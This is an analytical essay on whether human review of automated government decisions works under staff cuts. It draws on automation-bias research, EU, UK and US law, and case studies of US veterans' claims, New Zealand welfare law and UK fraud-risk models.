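Automation bias affects even reviewers with plenty of time. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flying tasks, some with a computer that warned them of most events. When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges without a computer.

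Experienced reviewers catch more of a computer's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Neither experiment varied how long people had, so we can't use them to estimate how much worse a government's reviewers will get after a 30% staff cut.

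*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports Dutch experiments in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who may have been unusually wary of algorithms because a scandal over childcare benefits had just exposed the harm one could do. Even so, the danger may be more that people trust any draft that looks finished than that they trust machines too much.

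In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and reached a harsher conclusion.

1. The policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that most people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore offer false reassurance, and help agencies to justify algorithms that they should not be using at all.
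4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who approved it.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. Under this proposal, a democratically accountable body would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

The best reply is that a weak check still helps the people whose cases it corrects. Suppose the software in the invented office gets 30 of its 600 daily decisions wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors correct 24 decisions a day, and even reviewers who catch only 20% correct six. Claimants also have somebody to complain to. Green could answer that the right comparison is with an office that never bought the software, perhaps because legislators would have refused it without the promise of review.

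Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on whether the software is already running. In an office that already uses it, dismissing the weak reviewers would make things worse. A government still deciding whether to adopt it should give little weight to a promise of review without evidence that the review works. That evidence also goes out of date when staff are cut. A trial in which reviewers had 24 minutes per case is weak evidence about reviewers who have 17, so an agency that followed Green's proposal would have to test its oversight again after every large cut.

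### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

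These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that assess benefit claims or grade pupils, and the later date to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older European rule that already applies, gives people a right not to face decisions with serious consequences made by software alone, unless a law, a contract or their explicit consent allows it. A decision still counts as automated if an official merely passes on the software's result. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the rule to a German credit-scoring company, because when a lender relies heavily on the company's score, the score in effect determines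 the decision.

Britain inherited this rule and loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, software may decide alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and ask for human review. In those cases, a person reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if someone asks.

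*Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece written against the change while it was still a bill, points to a weakness in both versions. The British welfare department uses a tool to suggest matches for sickness benefit claims, and an official then reviews each case. In its own risk assessment, the department acknowledges that officials might simply accept the suggestion.

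In the United States, the duty to review depends on the programme. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, requires someone with appropriate expertise to approve any refusal of treatment on medical grounds. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommends in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) guidance clarifying that this requirement covers refusals proposed by automated systems. The rule also applies to approvals for less treatment than the doctor requested, but software can grant full approvals on its own, an arrangement close to the last row of the table.

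None of these laws sets a minimum number of reviewers or minutes per review. A government can therefore cut its reviewers by a third and still comply on paper, at least until a court examines what the remaining reviewers do.

### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. It uses software heavily and has lost staff, so it is a good case for studying what happens to a promise of human review.

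At a congressional hearing on 13 July 2026, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said, "Every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee." FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* quotes both him and Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, who replied that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that "letting the computer do the work" could not make up for the loss. The Republican chairman, Tom Barrett, also wanted a human to make every decision. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports Budzinski's account that employees find the tools produce incorrect information.

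The main tool, Automated Decision Support, collects evidence and shows the examiner which requirements for a benefit the veteran seems to meet. A senior official told Congress in April that it "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). VA's plans may go further. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at Congress's audit office, told the July hearing that VA expects generative AI to be able to do "preliminary adjudication" of claims. In the written testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Thomas says that keeping a human in the loop is vital in work against fraud and improper payments, and that the federal government has a severe shortage of staff who understand AI.

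Orifici was talking about disability claims. In 2020, VA had already started approving another benefit without human review: the monthly payment to families of veterans who died of service-related conditions. The software reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, approves the payment and writes the letter. It cannot refuse a claim, and it sends any claim it cannot approve to staff.

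Congress wrote in 2022 that automation of VA claims "should not be end-to-end" and required VA to explain in a plan how it would follow that principle. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that VA did not tell Congress, in either the plan or its later supplement, that software was granting some of these claims on its own. The staff cuts cannot have caused this automation, which began almost five years before them.

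The software granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024, and the evidence supported most of them. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth an estimated $2.7 million or more. Nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most of the letters, for example, left out findings in the family's favour, which would bind officials in a later dispute. An analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions did not list all the evidence, and VA closed the report the same month without fixing the problem.

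The inspector general also found that nearly all the automated decisions lacked the full written explanation that VA's manual required. VA responded by removing the requirement for decisions by both people and software. Staff had often skipped the long explanation anyway, and the inspector general accepted that a short one may be enough in many cases, but software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one. Most families probably benefited, since a prompt payment with a poor letter is better than a long wait. It is worrying, though, that Congress had asked for human involvement and VA did not disclose that some decisions were made without it.

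The clearest measured example of a nominal review comes from VA's Philadelphia office and did not involve AI. One senior employee there gave final approval to about 85,300 claims in three years. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that this employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same job. In a sample of 32 of the employee's decisions from a six-month period, 27 had at least one error. The sample is small, but the true error rate for that period was probably above two-thirds. Some errors were procedural, while others led to an estimated $2.2 million or more in wrong payments.

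Managers knew how many claims the employee was approving. In October 2023, a district director told the office that it was "not physically possible" to approve so many and do the job properly. The office's leaders defended the employee, who mostly handled simple claims and accounted for more than 35% of the office's progress towards its annual goal. That progress counted in the director's own appraisal. The employee also passed the quality checks every year, because they covered less than 1% of the work.

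All this happened in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, when VA was hiring thousands of claims processors. Targets can therefore make a review superficial even without staff cuts, and cuts presumably strengthen the temptation to skimp on it.

NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reports that VA's benefits arm has lost 2,400 claims processors and 15% of its staff under the Trump administration, and has recently reopened hiring. The previous administration had added about three times as many processors as have been lost, so VA may still have more of them than in 2022. Employees must spend 80% of their hours each year working on cases. VA no longer makes allowances for time spent on training, meetings and computer failures, and employees who miss the targets risk losing their jobs.

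The average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in April 2026, and the backlog of claims older than 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000. The improvement started before the cuts, as the new recruits finished their training.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions got worse. VA reports that 83% of claims are free of errors, up from 79% in 2024. Officials prefer to cite a figure of 94%, which counts each issue within a claim separately. The two figures are compatible if a typical claim raises about three issues:

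0.94³ ≈ 0.83

Other evidence gives reason to doubt the accuracy of VA's decisions. Pending requests for a second review have doubled, and the share of claims refused rose from 35% in the 2024 fiscal year to 39% in late 2025. In the last three months of 2025, VA decided nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same months two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. A change in the mix of claims could explain some of this, and faster decisions produce more appeals even if the error rate stays the same. But an official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that VA checks its own work against a limited list, and that her auditors find more errors than VA does.

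VA employees blame both the pace of work and the software for errors. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports their accounts of mistakes by the claims tool that can delay benefits or lead to wrong refusals. A lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to click approve because "AI said it's good". The employees have grievances and the lawyer has clients to represent, and their accounts don't show how often these problems occur.

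Human decisions do not set a high standard either. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 34% of cases in which VA proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's payments in 2024. These errors came before the cuts, in cases that are probably harder than average.

Lawyers on VA's appeals board, the next layer of review, are under the same pressure. VA has raised their case quota, and 93% of those who answered a survey said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. Their union commissioned the survey during a conflict with VA over the quotas, so the percentage may be inflated. But a board lawyer explained that, to meet their quota, lawyers now send a case back after finding the first mistake and leave any others for someone else.

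VA could settle much of the argument with data it already has. The inspector general worked out the minutes per approval from VA's own records, so VA could publish the same average for every year since 2022, along with how often examiners reject what the software shows them. My guess is that VA's review of disability claims has become weaker since 2024 but is still more than a formality, since staff demonstrably do refuse, grant and return cases. (The official accuracy figures, taken alone, would suggest that it has become better.)

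### A human in the loop as a luxury

Few officials admit that they no longer have the resources for human review, but Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, came close at a conference on 21 October 2026. He called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

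Rojas was talking about AI agents that work on the department's computer networks, not about decisions on farm loans or food aid. He wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run alone only on well-protected networks with continuous monitoring. His remarks also aren't department policy, and a customs official at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. Still, Rojas gave the reason the arithmetic predicts. If the same shortage reaches an office that handles claims, its managers will face the same choice, but a mistake there could leave a family without food.

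### New Zealand's welfare law

New Zealand changed its law on automated benefit decisions before changing most of its practice. On 29 May 2026 its Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency, a procedure that speeds up a bill's passage. The main power, quoted in 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified parts of the law, "with appropriate safeguards". That clause does not itself require a person to look at a refusal before the claimant receives it.

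The National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) presents the government's case that automation will help the ministry deliver support efficiently and consistently, while the rules on who qualifies stay the same. The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. Software that applies fixed rules is easier to audit than a chatbot, but Robodebt also applied fixed rules, one of which was wrong.

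*Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, by Blueprint for Free Speech, a campaign group that opposes the law, objects that the law passed without committee hearings or public submissions. Hearings might have established what "appropriate" means. The bill became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes (Modernisation)* (2026) then amended nine welfare programmes from 4 September.

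The link to the 8,700 planned job cuts comes mainly from the PSA, a union that accused ministers of gambling that AI would fill the gap. The union has an interest in the matter, and the timing is weaker evidence than it looks because the government had announced the welfare change in its 2025 budget. To show that one led to the other, the union would need figures for the welfare ministry, such as how many people decided claims before and after September 2026. The law now allows the ministry to abolish some reviews, but it is too early to know how many it will.

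### Britain's risk models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to choose which benefit claims its staff check for fraud, and at least one caseworker reviews every claim the software flags. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) describes this system based on 51 freedom-of-information requests. One machine-learning model scores people who ask for an advance on their first benefit payment. The department was also piloting models for four other risks, such as undeclared savings or partners.

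This is a stronger safeguard than Robodebt had, but reviewers cannot correct bias in which cases the software selects. The department's own analysis found that the model for advances was biased by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Suppose it flags 10% of one nationality's claims and 5% of another's, although both groups commit fraud equally often. Even if caseworkers judged every flagged claim correctly, honest people in the first group would still be investigated about twice as often. The caseworkers would not notice, because they never see the claims that the software did not flag.

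Waiting for a review can also harm people. In 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended until a review team could look at their claims. This team used data matching, not the newer models. The department later told Osamor that it had suspended 177,638 claims in all and reinstated 7,221. Many of the others may have been fraudulent, since organised gangs had targeted the benefit during the pandemic, and some were perhaps still waiting for review. Even if the review is thorough, an honest claimant who waits three months for it goes three months without the money, and every reviewer the department loses makes the wait longer.
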